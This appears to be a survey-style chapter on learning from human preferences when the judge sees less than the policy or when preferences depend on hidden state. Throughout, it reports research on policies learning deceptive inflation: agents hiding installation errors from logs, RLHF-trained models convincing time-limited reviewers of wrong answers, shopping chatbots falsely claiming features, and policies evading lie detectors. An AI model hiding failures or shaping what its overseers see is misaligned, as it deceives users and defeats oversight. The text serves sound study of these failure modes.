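The reference solution may also be a poor choice of information for the expert. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Kara and Ersoy in which the expert instead saw a critique of the learner's own attempt, which repeated the correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Learners trained this way scored 5.3 points higher than those whose expert saw the reference solution. The critique changed the expert's scores mainly where the attempt went wrong, whereas the reference changed them at every token, including the correct ones. A gain over the untrained model doesn't show that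 the learner used what the expert knew, so a developer who tries either kind of information should also train one model with the reference section left out.

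## Learning from preferences when the judge sees less than the policy

In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed on video to be holding it, so people approved. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites this as an early example of feedback based on a mistaken belief. Here the learner has access to more information than the judge, the reverse of the gap in the previous sections. The learner can do what the judge approves of, but the judge bases that approval on a partial view.

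### How the partial view enters the reward

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze the problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to people's comparisons and trains a policy on it. In their model the policy sees the full state, while the judge sees only $o(\tau)$, a partial record of the trajectory $\tau$. From this record the judge forms a belief $B(\tau' \mid o)$ about which trajectory took place. If $G(\tau')$ is the true total reward of a trajectory, the judge values the record at its expected total:

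$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o(\tau))\, G(\tau').$$

The judge's choices then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected totals as scores. Standard RLHF fits a score $r(\tau)$ as if the judge had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the fitted scores reproduce the judge's choice probabilities. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in scores, so $r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2) = G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_1) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau_2)$ for every pair. The score is therefore $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant, and training maximizes

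$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)] \quad\text{instead of}\quad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G(\tau)].$$

Training maximizes how good the behavior looks to the judge. The derivation assumes that a given trajectory always looks the same to it. The result also applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

The two objectives can differ when the judge's belief is reasonable but out of date. Suppose the judge knew which policy had produced a record, knew all the probabilities of the environment, and applied Bayes' rule. Under a fixed policy, the states and the judge's observations form an HMM, and the judge's beliefs, averaged over everything the policy does, match the true frequencies of the trajectories. Overestimates and underestimates then cancel, and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi)$. But a reward model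 scores a record the same way whichever policy produced it. As training changes the policy, the policy can come to rely on behavior that the judge had good reason to consider rare.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the judge's mistakes about a trajectory with two quantities, the overestimation error and the underestimation error:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\text{obs}}(\tau)).$$

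Let $\bar E^+(\pi)$ and $\bar E^-(\pi)$ be their averages over the trajectories of a policy $\pi$. They use these to define two failures relative to a reference policy, usually the truly best one:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy looks better than the reference, and the judge overestimates it more: $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $\bar E^+$ are both higher.
- **Overjustification.** The policy is worse than the reference, but the judge underestimates it less: $J$ and $\bar E^-$ are both lower.

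Overjustification is the less familiar of the two. The paper's example is a student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could report on the past week in fifteen minutes and use the remaining time to plan the next one. Spending the whole hour on the report gives the advisor a more accurate picture but makes worse use of the meeting.

Their theorem concerns a policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not $J$, and a policy $\pi^*$ that maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Relative to $\pi^*$, the policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that $E^+ - E^- = G_{\text{obs}} - G$ for every trajectory, since at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging gives $\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$ for every policy. Writing this for both policies, subtracting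 and rearranging gives

$$\begin{aligned}
&\big[\bar E^+(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - \bar E^+(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\bar E^-(\pi^*) - \bar E^-(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big] \\
&\qquad = \big[J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) - J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*)\big] + \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{obs}})\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Both brackets on the second line are positive because each policy is better by its own standard, so at least one bracket on the first line must be positive too. The policy shows deceptive inflation if the bracket with $\bar E^+$ is positive, and overjustification if the bracket with $\bar E^-$ is positive.

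The theorem classifies the failure but does not quantify the lost reward. It also does not assume that the policy intends to deceive. In one example, an episode sometimes begins in a very bad state that the policy did not cause, and the policy gives up a later reward because collecting it would reveal how the episode began.

Misleading the judge is not always a fault, because a policy can look better than it is and still be the best available. Similarly, *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) argues that an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes block some of the person's observations to communicate more important private information.

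### Two software installations

In the first of two examples from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs a driver and can then try to install a second package. The judge reads only the log. Installing the second package earns 10 points, and failing loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and hiding a failure loses a further $r$ points. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the judge assigns probability $q$ to a hidden failure and $1-q$ to the agent never having tried.

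An open failure looks like a loss of 5, while a hidden one looks like an average loss of $q(5+r)$. Hiding errors therefore looks better whenever

$$q < \frac{5}{5+r}.$$

With $r = 1$ the threshold is 0.83, so a judge who thinks 80% of silent logs conceal a failure still rewards the agent for concealing failures.

Making the judge more suspicious does not always help. If the installation succeeds with a probability below 1/3, the agent should stop after the driver, but a suspicious judge marks down the silent log that stopping leaves. When the judge's suspicion is above the threshold, the agent attempts the installation openly, mainly to show that it isn't hiding anything. As long as success is possible, no value of $q$ makes stopping look best to the judge, because an attempt with errors suppressed produces either a visible success or the same silent log.

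In the second example, the package is worth 5 points and a failure costs 1. Ordinary logs record only errors, so a successful installation is silent. A detailed log would show the success, but the judge dislikes reading it, which costs $r$ points. Here $q$ is the judge's belief that a silent log means a quiet success. The agent can get the credit for a silent log, $5q$, simply by stopping, without risking a visible error. If $p$ is the chance of success, stopping looks better than installing with a detailed log whenever

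$$q > \frac{p(6-r) - 1}{5}.$$

A quiet installation never looks best, although it is the right choice in the cases below.

Lang and colleagues trained two reward models, a standard one and one that included the judge's belief, on the exact choice probabilities of a simulated judge with $r = 1$. The last column gives the true reward that standard training loses compared with the best policy.

| Example and chance of success | $q$ | Standard training | Training that models the belief | Best policy | Loss |
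|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.5 | 0.5 | Hides errors (inflation) | Hides errors | Installs openly | 0.5 |
| First, 0.1 | 0.9 | Installs openly (overjustification) | Stops | Stops | 3.5 |
| Second, 0.5 | 0.9 | Stops (both) | Installs quietly | Installs quietly | 2 |
| Second, 0.5 | 0.1 | Installs with a detailed log (overjustification) | Installs quietly | Installs quietly | 0.5 |

Modeling the judge's belief led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the feedback there did not fully determine the reward. When they varied $q$ and $r$, standard training switched policies exactly at the predicted threshold in the first example and, with four exceptions, in the second. These experiments test the mathematics in tiny environments where the learner knows the judge's belief exactly.

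### When the feedback fits more than one reward

The failure in the first row remains even with perfect knowledge of the judge's belief. Comparisons reveal only the expected total for each record, up to a constant. Two return functions are therefore indistinguishable if they give the same expected total for every record. Lang and colleagues prove that these are exactly the functions

$$G + D + c, \qquad \text{where } \sum_{\tau} B(\tau \mid o)\, D(\tau) = 0 \text{ for every record } o,$$

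$c$ is a constant, and $D$ is itself a total of rewards for single states. They call the set of possible $D$ the ambiguity.

Suppose outcomes X and Y produce the same record, and a judge who sees that record gives each a probability of one half. A third outcome, Z, is clearly visible and worth 3. The judge values the shared record at $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2$ whether X is worth 4 and Y is worth 0, or the reverse. In both cases the judge prefers the shared record to Z with probability $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$. No number of further comparisons can distinguish the two cases, even though the best choice is X in the first and Y in the second.

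Modeling the belief can produce a worse result than standard training. Standard training scores X and Y at 2 each, so it picks Z and earns 3. A learner that models the belief might infer rewards of (4, 0) for X and Y when the true rewards are (0, 4), pick X and earn nothing. Lang and colleagues construct a similar case, but leave open how a learner should choose among rewards that fit the feedback equally well, or how it should act cautiously when it cannot determine which are correct.

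The first installation example has this problem because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The feedback determines only the average value of these two kinds of success. A learner may therefore assign a high value to success with errors suppressed, and keep suppressing them.

The ambiguity vanishes in several situations:

- **The observations are noisy but informative.** Suppose outcome A is worth −1 and outcome B is worth 2, both are equally likely beforehand, and the judge's signal is right two times in three. The judge then values a signal of A at 0 and a signal of B at 1. A learner that knows the judge's belief can multiply this difference by 3 to recover the true one.
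- **Other records fill the gap.** In the second installation example, the unambiguous logs determine what stopping is worth. The judge's value for a silent log then determines what a quiet success is worth.
- **Timing separates the states.** Two states may look alike but tend to last for different lengths of time. A judge who knows this assigns them different probabilities after short and long delays, which gives the learner enough equations to find both rewards.

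A developer will know the judge's belief only approximately. Lang and colleagues also prove that if the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But the factor between the two errors can be large, depending on how clearly the judge's beliefs separate the possibilities. If the noisy signal above were right only 51% of the time, the learner would have to multiply the apparent difference by 50. A developer who assumed 52% would multiply by 25 and recover only half of the true difference.

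The second installation example shows how such an error can change the policy. With $q = 0.1$, a silent log looks 0.5 points better than stopping. Dividing this difference by 0.1 gives the correct value of 5 for a quiet success. If the developer assumes $q = 0.2$, the result is 2.5, which is less than the 4 points for a success with a detailed log. The learner then goes back to writing detailed logs, even though the developer modeled the judge.

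### Judges short of time or facts

People with limited time can fail in the same way as judges with limited access. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to check a language model's answers. RLHF made the model better at convincing people that its answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long texts and by 18.3% for programming problems.

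Shopping advice is a cleaner test because the experimenter controls which facts each party has. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot sees a table of product features that the customer cannot see. The customer needs a particular feature, talks to the chatbot, decides whether to buy and rates the conversation. True utility is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. During training with a simulated customer, ratings climbed steadily while true utility fell below zero.

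They then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. One had learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer saw how the purchase turned out.

| Ratings used in training | Rating after the conversation (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
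| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who monitored only immediate ratings would have seen little reason to prefer the second chatbot.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined how such training affects a chatbot's claims. When the chatbot's information showed that the cheapest product lacked the desired feature, the share of answers claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the product had the feature, the share rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. If the three situations are equally common, the chatbot's information supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards.

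Liang and colleagues estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs changed less than its claims did, so the chatbot had not simply become confused. This is a form of deceptive inflation that the theory of Lang and colleagues does not cover, because they assume that the judge's observations depend only on the state of the world, while the chatbot writes much of what the customer sees. The evidence is limited because a language model supplied the training ratings and the chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024.

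### Giving the judge a better view

The shopping experiment also tests a remedy, delaying the rating until the judge knows the outcome. Real outcomes can be slow or harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. The simulator can make errors, but they must not depend on what the chatbot told the customer, or the chatbot could gain by influencing those errors. Liang and colleagues note that a simple simulation may be inadequate when a decision has consequences over many stages.

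Hindsight matters for judging single steps too. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had a model rank possible actions in household tasks, first with only the steps so far and then with increasing amounts of what followed. Showing the full trajectory moved actions by an average of 3.30 places in the ranking. In one task, the agent had to heat a mug before putting it away. With only the steps so far, the judge gave 0.79 to putting the mug away too early and 0.20 to opening the microwave. Its score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 when the visible steps included heating the mug, and to 0.76 with the full trajectory. A developer who trains on step scores from a judge without hindsight may therefore penalize necessary preparation.

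When an agent operates a computer, the judge is usually a model that reads screenshots, which may not show whether the agent succeeded. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to turn off notifications, but no screenshot showed whether the switch was on. So a second agent, acting as the judge, inspected the computer directly. It noticed a notification still on the desktop, ran several commands and concluded that the task had failed.

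Access alone is not enough if the judge doesn't check the right things. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges by how often they agreed with the true outcome, averaged over desktop, mobile and web tasks. Judges built on a small 4-billion-parameter model agreed in 63% to 65% of cases when they saw only recorded screenshots. Agreement rose to 69.6% when the same model directed a second program that inspected the computer, but was 68.1% when the much larger GPT-5.4 directed the program instead. In one case, the agent had to add notes to every slide of a presentation. GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of all the slides and never reached a verdict, although finding a single slide without notes would have shown that the agent had failed.

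Training the small model to decide what to check and when to stop raised agreement to 74.1%. Skipping inspection increased both the judge's reward for a correct verdict and its penalty for a wrong one. When Wang and colleagues used the verdicts as rewards, the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four attempts rose by 3.2 points. The method can extend reliable judgment to new tasks, but it needs training tasks whose true outcome a program can determine. The trained judge also gained only 1.25 points on web tasks, where it still disagreed with the true outcome in more than a third of cases.

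A judge can also have all the evidence and overlook it. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge the decisive screenshot along with others from the same trajectory. The judge's accuracy fell as they added more screenshots, but not when they added meaningless images of the same total length. Their own judge works from a written timeline and asks focused questions about one screenshot at a time. On unfamiliar test tasks, agents trained on its scores had a success rate 3.3 percentage points higher (standard error 1.15) than agents trained on hand-written rules. The agents trained on the rules did better on the training tasks, which suggests that they had partly learned to satisfy those particular rules.

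Even this judge depends on the screenshots containing the answer. On a benchmark of trajectories whose outcome was unclear from the screenshots, it scored 74.2 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed successes and false approvals, while a human expert scored 82.2.

### Asking the policy what it knows

The policy often has the information the judge lacks, so the judge could ask the policy for it. This helps only if the policy answers honestly, and a policy trained on the judge's approval has the same incentive to shape its answers as to shape its logs. Reading the information from the policy's internal activations avoids relying on its answers, but it requires translating those activations into concepts the judge uses, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

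A lie detector can give the judge some of the information it lacks. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations and estimates whether an answer is deceptive. The simulated judge cannot recognize a lie unaided. It prefers a lie to the truth 73% of the time when the detector misses the lie, and 12% of the time when the detector flags it. The detector affects only the preference labels, so the policy does not need it after training.

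The labels reward honesty, but they also reward lies that the detector misses. The earlier study *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that training can lead to either. The method therefore depends on the detector catching lies reliably enough, including the kinds that training against it would encourage.

### Modeling what the judge believes

The remaining option is to accept the partial view and correct for it, as in the installation examples. This is hard mainly because nobody can write down the probability a person assigns to every possible trajectory, and people don't think in such terms. Lang and Forré propose describing beliefs by features instead, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The judge's belief about a record is then a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present, and the judge's evaluation is the sum of each feature's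 strength times its value. If a developer knows that the judge believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer can count the approval in favor of grasping, and the learner gets no credit for holding the hand in front of the ball.

The ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs about the available records vary enough to separate every combination of features that can occur. In the example with X and Y, one more record would be enough if it led the judge to consider X three times as likely as Y. The judge would value this record at 3 if the rewards were (4, 0) and at 1 if they were (0, 4). The records don't have to come from the learner's own work. A developer could show the judge simulated situations or select trajectories that the judge can evaluate correctly, provided the judge values the same features in the same way elsewhere.

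A developer also doesn't need to know the judge's exact list of features. Lang and Forré prove that a larger model of beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every return function and feedback pattern that the true model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, from which a linear function might recover the features that people use. They report no experiments on this proposal, which assumes that the linear function exists, that it also matches the judge's mistaken beliefs, and that the judge's values stay fixed. The last assumption rules out a judge whose mood changes or whose type is unknown.

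## Learning from preferences that depend on a hidden state

Even when the judge misses nothing, a reward model can be wrong if the judge's preferences depend on something the model does not receive as input, such as an earlier observation, the judge's mood or which of many judges is answering.

### One observation, two beliefs

Suppose a judge at the two doors sees everything, including the prize, and prefers the run with the higher payoff. In the first run, the learner hears two sounds from the left and opens the left door. In the second, it hears a sound from the right, then one from the left, and also opens the left door. Both runs end with the same observation and action, but the learner's belief that the prize is behind the left door is 0.970 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The learner therefore finds the prize more often in runs of the first kind. If the judge settles ties with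 a coin flip, those runs win 73% of the comparisons.

A reward model that scores each step from the latest observation and the action can fit this preference only through the second listen, the one step at which the runs differ. It has to score listening higher after a sound from the left than after a sound from the right, but the mirror-image runs, which end at the right door, require the opposite. If the data contain both kinds of comparison equally often, the best fit predicts 50% for each. A reward model that receives the belief avoids this conflict because it can score opening a door by the probability that the prize is behind it.

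### A judge whose state of mind changes

In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) model a judge with an internal state $u_h$ that the learner never sees. At each step $h$, the learner sees only a state $s_h$, which has the Markov property. When a person reads a chatbot's answer, for example, the visible state is the text so far, and the internal state might be amusement, frustration or confidence that the text is making progress. The reward $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$ depends on both states and the learner's action $a_h$. The learner receives only feedback such as a thumbs-up, which becomes more likely as the reward rises.

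The internal state may depend on the entire past, including its own earlier values, so the hidden part of this model need not be Markov, as it would be in a POMDP. Let $g_h(\tau_h)$ be the distribution of the internal state given the visible history $\tau_h$, and let $F$ be the set of steps at which the judge gives feedback. The value of a policy is then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h \in F} \mathbb{E}_{u \sim g_h(\tau_h)}\big[r_h(s_h, u, a_h)\big]\Big].$$

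The learner therefore doesn't need to know how the judge's moods evolve, only the average reward after each visible history. For their guarantees, Kausik and colleagues also assume that the visible history fully determines the internal state.

The best policy now depends on the history, even though the visible state is Markov. One of their examples amounts to an assistant that sees at each step whether the user is quiet or gives a signal. The user is quiet at the first step, and a coin flip decides at every later one. The judge approves if the assistant offers help until the first signal and never afterwards. An assistant with a memory can always succeed, but if the user is quiet at the third step, an assistant that sees only the present state and the step number can't tell whether the user gave a signal at the second. Each of these two histories has probability 1/4 and they require opposite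 actions, so this assistant fails in at least a quarter of all runs.

Treating every history as a separate state would solve this, but at an exponential cost. Kausik and colleagues avoid part of this cost because only the reward depends on the history, while the transitions depend only on the visible state. With $S$ visible states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $p$ feedback steps per episode, one of their algorithms falls short of the best policy over $T$ episodes by a total of at most order

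$$\Big(pS\sqrt{HA} + \sum_{h \in F} \sqrt{d_h c_h}\Big)\sqrt{T},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The term with $S$ is the cost of learning the transitions. The numbers $d_h$ and $c_h$ measure how varied the possible reward functions are, and they can still be exponentially large if the developer assumes little about the judge.

### What feedback along the way adds

A combination lock shows how much intermediate feedback can help. The lock has $H$ digits with $A$ options each, and a click may sound after a digit, but only if every digit so far is correct. A learner that hears the clicks can find the digits one at a time. With six digits and ten options, it has at most 60 candidates to test, though it must test each one several times if the clicks are faint. If the only click comes at the end, it has up to a million combinations to test. Kausik and colleagues prove that when feedback comes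 only at the end, every algorithm needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with $H$.

An algorithm must also be able to use the clicks. The guarantee above remains exponential for the lock because that algorithm learns the reward at each step separately. Kausik and colleagues obtain a polynomial guarantee for a method that learns values of histories and ties each step's value to the next. In practice, they recommend sharing one value network across all steps instead of using a separate network for each. These results concern the number of episodes needed, not the amount of computation, and the lock is an ideal case in which each piece of feedback confirms all the steps before it.

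### Why a comparison can't be treated as a rating

A system that learns while people use it has to choose which two answers to show them. A developer might treat each pair of runs as one large run, treat the judge's preference for the first over the second as its rating, and apply any algorithm that maximizes ratings. Kausik and colleagues show that this always fails unless all policies are equally good. The rating of a pair is the difference in value between its two policies, so

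$$\max_{\pi, \pi'} \big[V(\pi) - V(\pi')\big] = \max_\pi V(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} V(\pi').$$

The algorithm learns to show the best policy next to the worst. In the two-door problem, if the options are the best policy, worth 5.16, and opening a door at random, worth −45, it ends up showing one of each, and the average loss stays at 25 points per run.

Their repair keeps only policies that could still be the best given the data so far. Among these, it shows the two whose difference in value is most uncertain. Both policies improve as the data rule out bad candidates, and the total loss grows at the same rate in $T$ as with ratings. The problem comes from choosing what to show, so it doesn't arise when a developer fits a reward model to existing comparisons.

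### Judges who differ from one another

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or instructions.

They prove that pooled comparisons act like an election under the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of judges who prefer answer $a$ to answer $c$, and let $\hat u$ be the fitted Bradley–Terry scores. If the data contain every pair equally often, the best fit without regularization satisfies

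$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat u(a) - \hat u(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c) \qquad \text{for every } a.$$

The left side sums the win rates the model predicts for $a$, and the right side sums the actual win rates. Raising $\hat u(a)$ raises the left side, so an answer with a higher average win rate must get a higher score.

For example, suppose 60% of judges rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The scores in the table are relative to C.

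| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but the reward model ranks B first. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have come first, so including C changes the order of A and B even though C is nobody's favorite. Judges can also exploit the rule. If the majority falsely ranks B last, the average win rates become 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and the majority gets its favorite.

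The comparisons also don't show how strongly people feel. Suppose the minority values B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0, while the majority values A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0. The average value is 6 for A and 1.4 for B. If the majority values A at only 1.1, A's average drops to 0.66, below B's, but every judge still makes the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such data. In their example, a chatbot that advises on college admissions learns not to mention a grant for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content. The Borda count does give the same ranking as average value when the hidden context acts like noise that is independent and identically distributed across answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that giving full weight to strong feelings could let a few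 people with extreme preferences dominate.

### Learning a distribution of scores

Their remedy gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the scores of answer $a$ have a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and training fits both to

$$\Pr(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

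where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, called categorical, assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores. A wide distribution marks an answer on which hidden context matters. For a whole dataset, the ratio

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_a) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_a^2]}$$

measures how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explain.

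Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset in which judges chose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model received no label showing which instruction applied. With normal distributions, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the combined data, so the method detected the mixture.

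They then tested whether the reward models preferred unsafe answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. The cautious versions score each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

| Reward model | Prefers the unsafe answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
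| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement comes from the caution, since the means of the distributions did worse than a single score. Caution penalizes any answer that judges disagree about, which helps when the disagreement is about harm but would also count against the grant in the admissions example. The test measured only which answers the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained with those models would behave.

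Later work has developed the idea in other directions but hasn't directly tested this method. *MiCRo* (2025) treats the judge's group as a hidden variable and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group, with weights that depend on the prompt. Two groups would be enough to describe the judges of A, B and C, but someone would still have to decide how to combine the groups' wishes. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) infers the judge's criterion from a few example comparisons supplied with the question. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) also combines a learned distribution with caution, when assigning people or resources. Its method predicted choices in unfamiliar contexts more accurately than four alternatives.

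### Fitting the reward to beliefs

When the hidden state belongs to the world, the learner can estimate it. Zolnouri and Cayci analyze a procedure with three stages:

1. Fit the transition and observation probabilities of a POMDP to recorded observations and actions, using a version of expectation-maximization that takes gradient steps.
2. Run the belief update along every trajectory that the judge compared.
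3. Describe each step by its features averaged over the belief, $\phi(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\,\phi(s, a)$, add these up along the trajectory, and fit a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the totals.

They assume that the judge scores a trajectory by the expected reward under the correct beliefs. A judge who reacts to the actual outcome, like the one in the example with two agreeing sounds, violates this assumption.

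Errors in the fitted model carry over to the beliefs and from there to the reward. Each belief update introduces a new error, of average size at most $c$, which is proportional to the errors in the model's parameters. The update also passes on the old error, multiplied on average by at most

$$\alpha = (1 - \kappa_P)(4 - 3\kappa_\Phi).$$

Here $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. Overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. After $t$ steps, the average belief error is at most

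$$\frac{1 - \alpha^t}{1 - \alpha}\, c.$$

The mixing condition, $\alpha < 1$, keeps this bound from growing indefinitely. In the four-state example, $\kappa_P = 0.71$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.32$, so $\alpha = 0.88$ and the limit is about eight times $c$.

This condition is strict. When the prize at the two doors switches sides with probability 0.1, the overlaps are 0.2 and 0.3, so $\alpha$ is 2.48. An earlier section showed that the filter for this problem still forgets its starting belief, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It holds only if the prize switches with a probability of at least 0.34. At that rate, a second agreeing sound raises the belief only from 0.85 to 0.90, so the guarantee applies mainly where the history adds little. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be too strict for states that change slowly or almost predictably.

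The error in the reward parameters then has two main parts. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_b},$$

where $d$ is the number of reward parameters, $N$ the number of comparisons and $\varepsilon_b$ a bound on the average belief error along a trajectory. More comparisons shrink only the part with $N$. To halve the other part, the developer has to reduce the belief error to a quarter. The constants matter in practice, because one of them grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory. It is about 10 for the ten-step trajectories in their experiment, but would be nearly 500 million for 100 steps with the same settings.

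### Synthetic tests of each stage

Zolnouri and Cayci tested the stages separately on artificial problems. For the belief update, they built POMDPs with 20 states, altered the probabilities slightly, and ran the correct and altered filters on the same histories. The difference between the beliefs rose at first and then leveled off. It was larger for higher values of $\alpha$ and grew in proportion to the alteration.

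The model-fitting experiment was limited to five POMDPs that met the theory's requirements. Each was fitted to 80,000 recordings of 200 steps, starting near the correct parameters. After 20 rounds, the typical error had fallen to 42% of its starting value, compared with 29% for a reference run that approximated unlimited data. The method can therefore work under favorable conditions, but the experiment doesn't measure how often those conditions occur.

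The reward experiments added belief errors of a chosen size, from 0.05 to 0.30, instead of fitting a POMDP and running a filter. They used between 10 and 50,000 simulated comparisons. More comparisons reduced the error in the reward, and larger belief errors generally increased it, as the theory predicts. No experiment ran all three stages together or used human judges.

### Rewards that read the whole trajectory

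The Bradley–Terry model needs only one score per trajectory, so a recurrent network or a transformer can read the whole trajectory and produce that score without a POMDP. This network can represent any preference that depends on the visible history, such as the rule about offering help until the first signal. However, a single score does not clearly divide credit among the steps.

| Input to the reward model | Preferences it can represent | Credit for single steps | Additional requirement |
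|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation | Those that do not depend on the past | Available, but wrong if the past matters | None |
| Belief | Those that depend on a hidden state of the world | Expected reward of each step | An accurate POMDP |
| Visible state and stage of the task | Those that depend on a finite number of stages | Available | A description of the stages |
| Whole trajectory | Any that depend on the visible history | Not determined by comparisons of whole runs | Usually more comparisons |

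A developer can try to recover step-level credit by training the network to output a running score $f(h_t)$ after each step and crediting the step with the change, $f(h_t) - f(h_{t-1})$. These changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, whatever the scores in between. Comparisons of complete runs constrain only the final scores, so the credit for a success at the two doors might go to the second sound or to opening the door. Without discounting, both divisions give every run the same total and so rank policies the same way, but one may be much easier to learn from. Feedback during the run, like the clicks of the combination lock, would constrain the scores in between.

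An automaton that tracks the stage of a task avoids this ambiguity. In *RLAF*, Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) learn a reward $r(s, q, a)$ in which $q$ is the automaton's current stage. In one of their games, an agent must collect a key, a sword and a shield before fighting a dragon. Standing next to the dragon with the sword is different from standing there without it, and $q$ records the difference. The visible state and the stage together have the Markov property, so ordinary methods can assign a value to each step.

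The automaton also replaces the judge, ranking trajectories by how many subgoals they complete in the right order and breaking ties by the distance to the next subgoal. Across six simulated tasks, Alinejad and colleagues found that agents trained on these preferences usually learned at least as efficiently as agents trained on hand-written rewards. In the dragon game, they also tested a variant that scores partial runs by the learned values of the automaton's transitions. Agents that continued from runs with above-median scores finished the task 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the rest.

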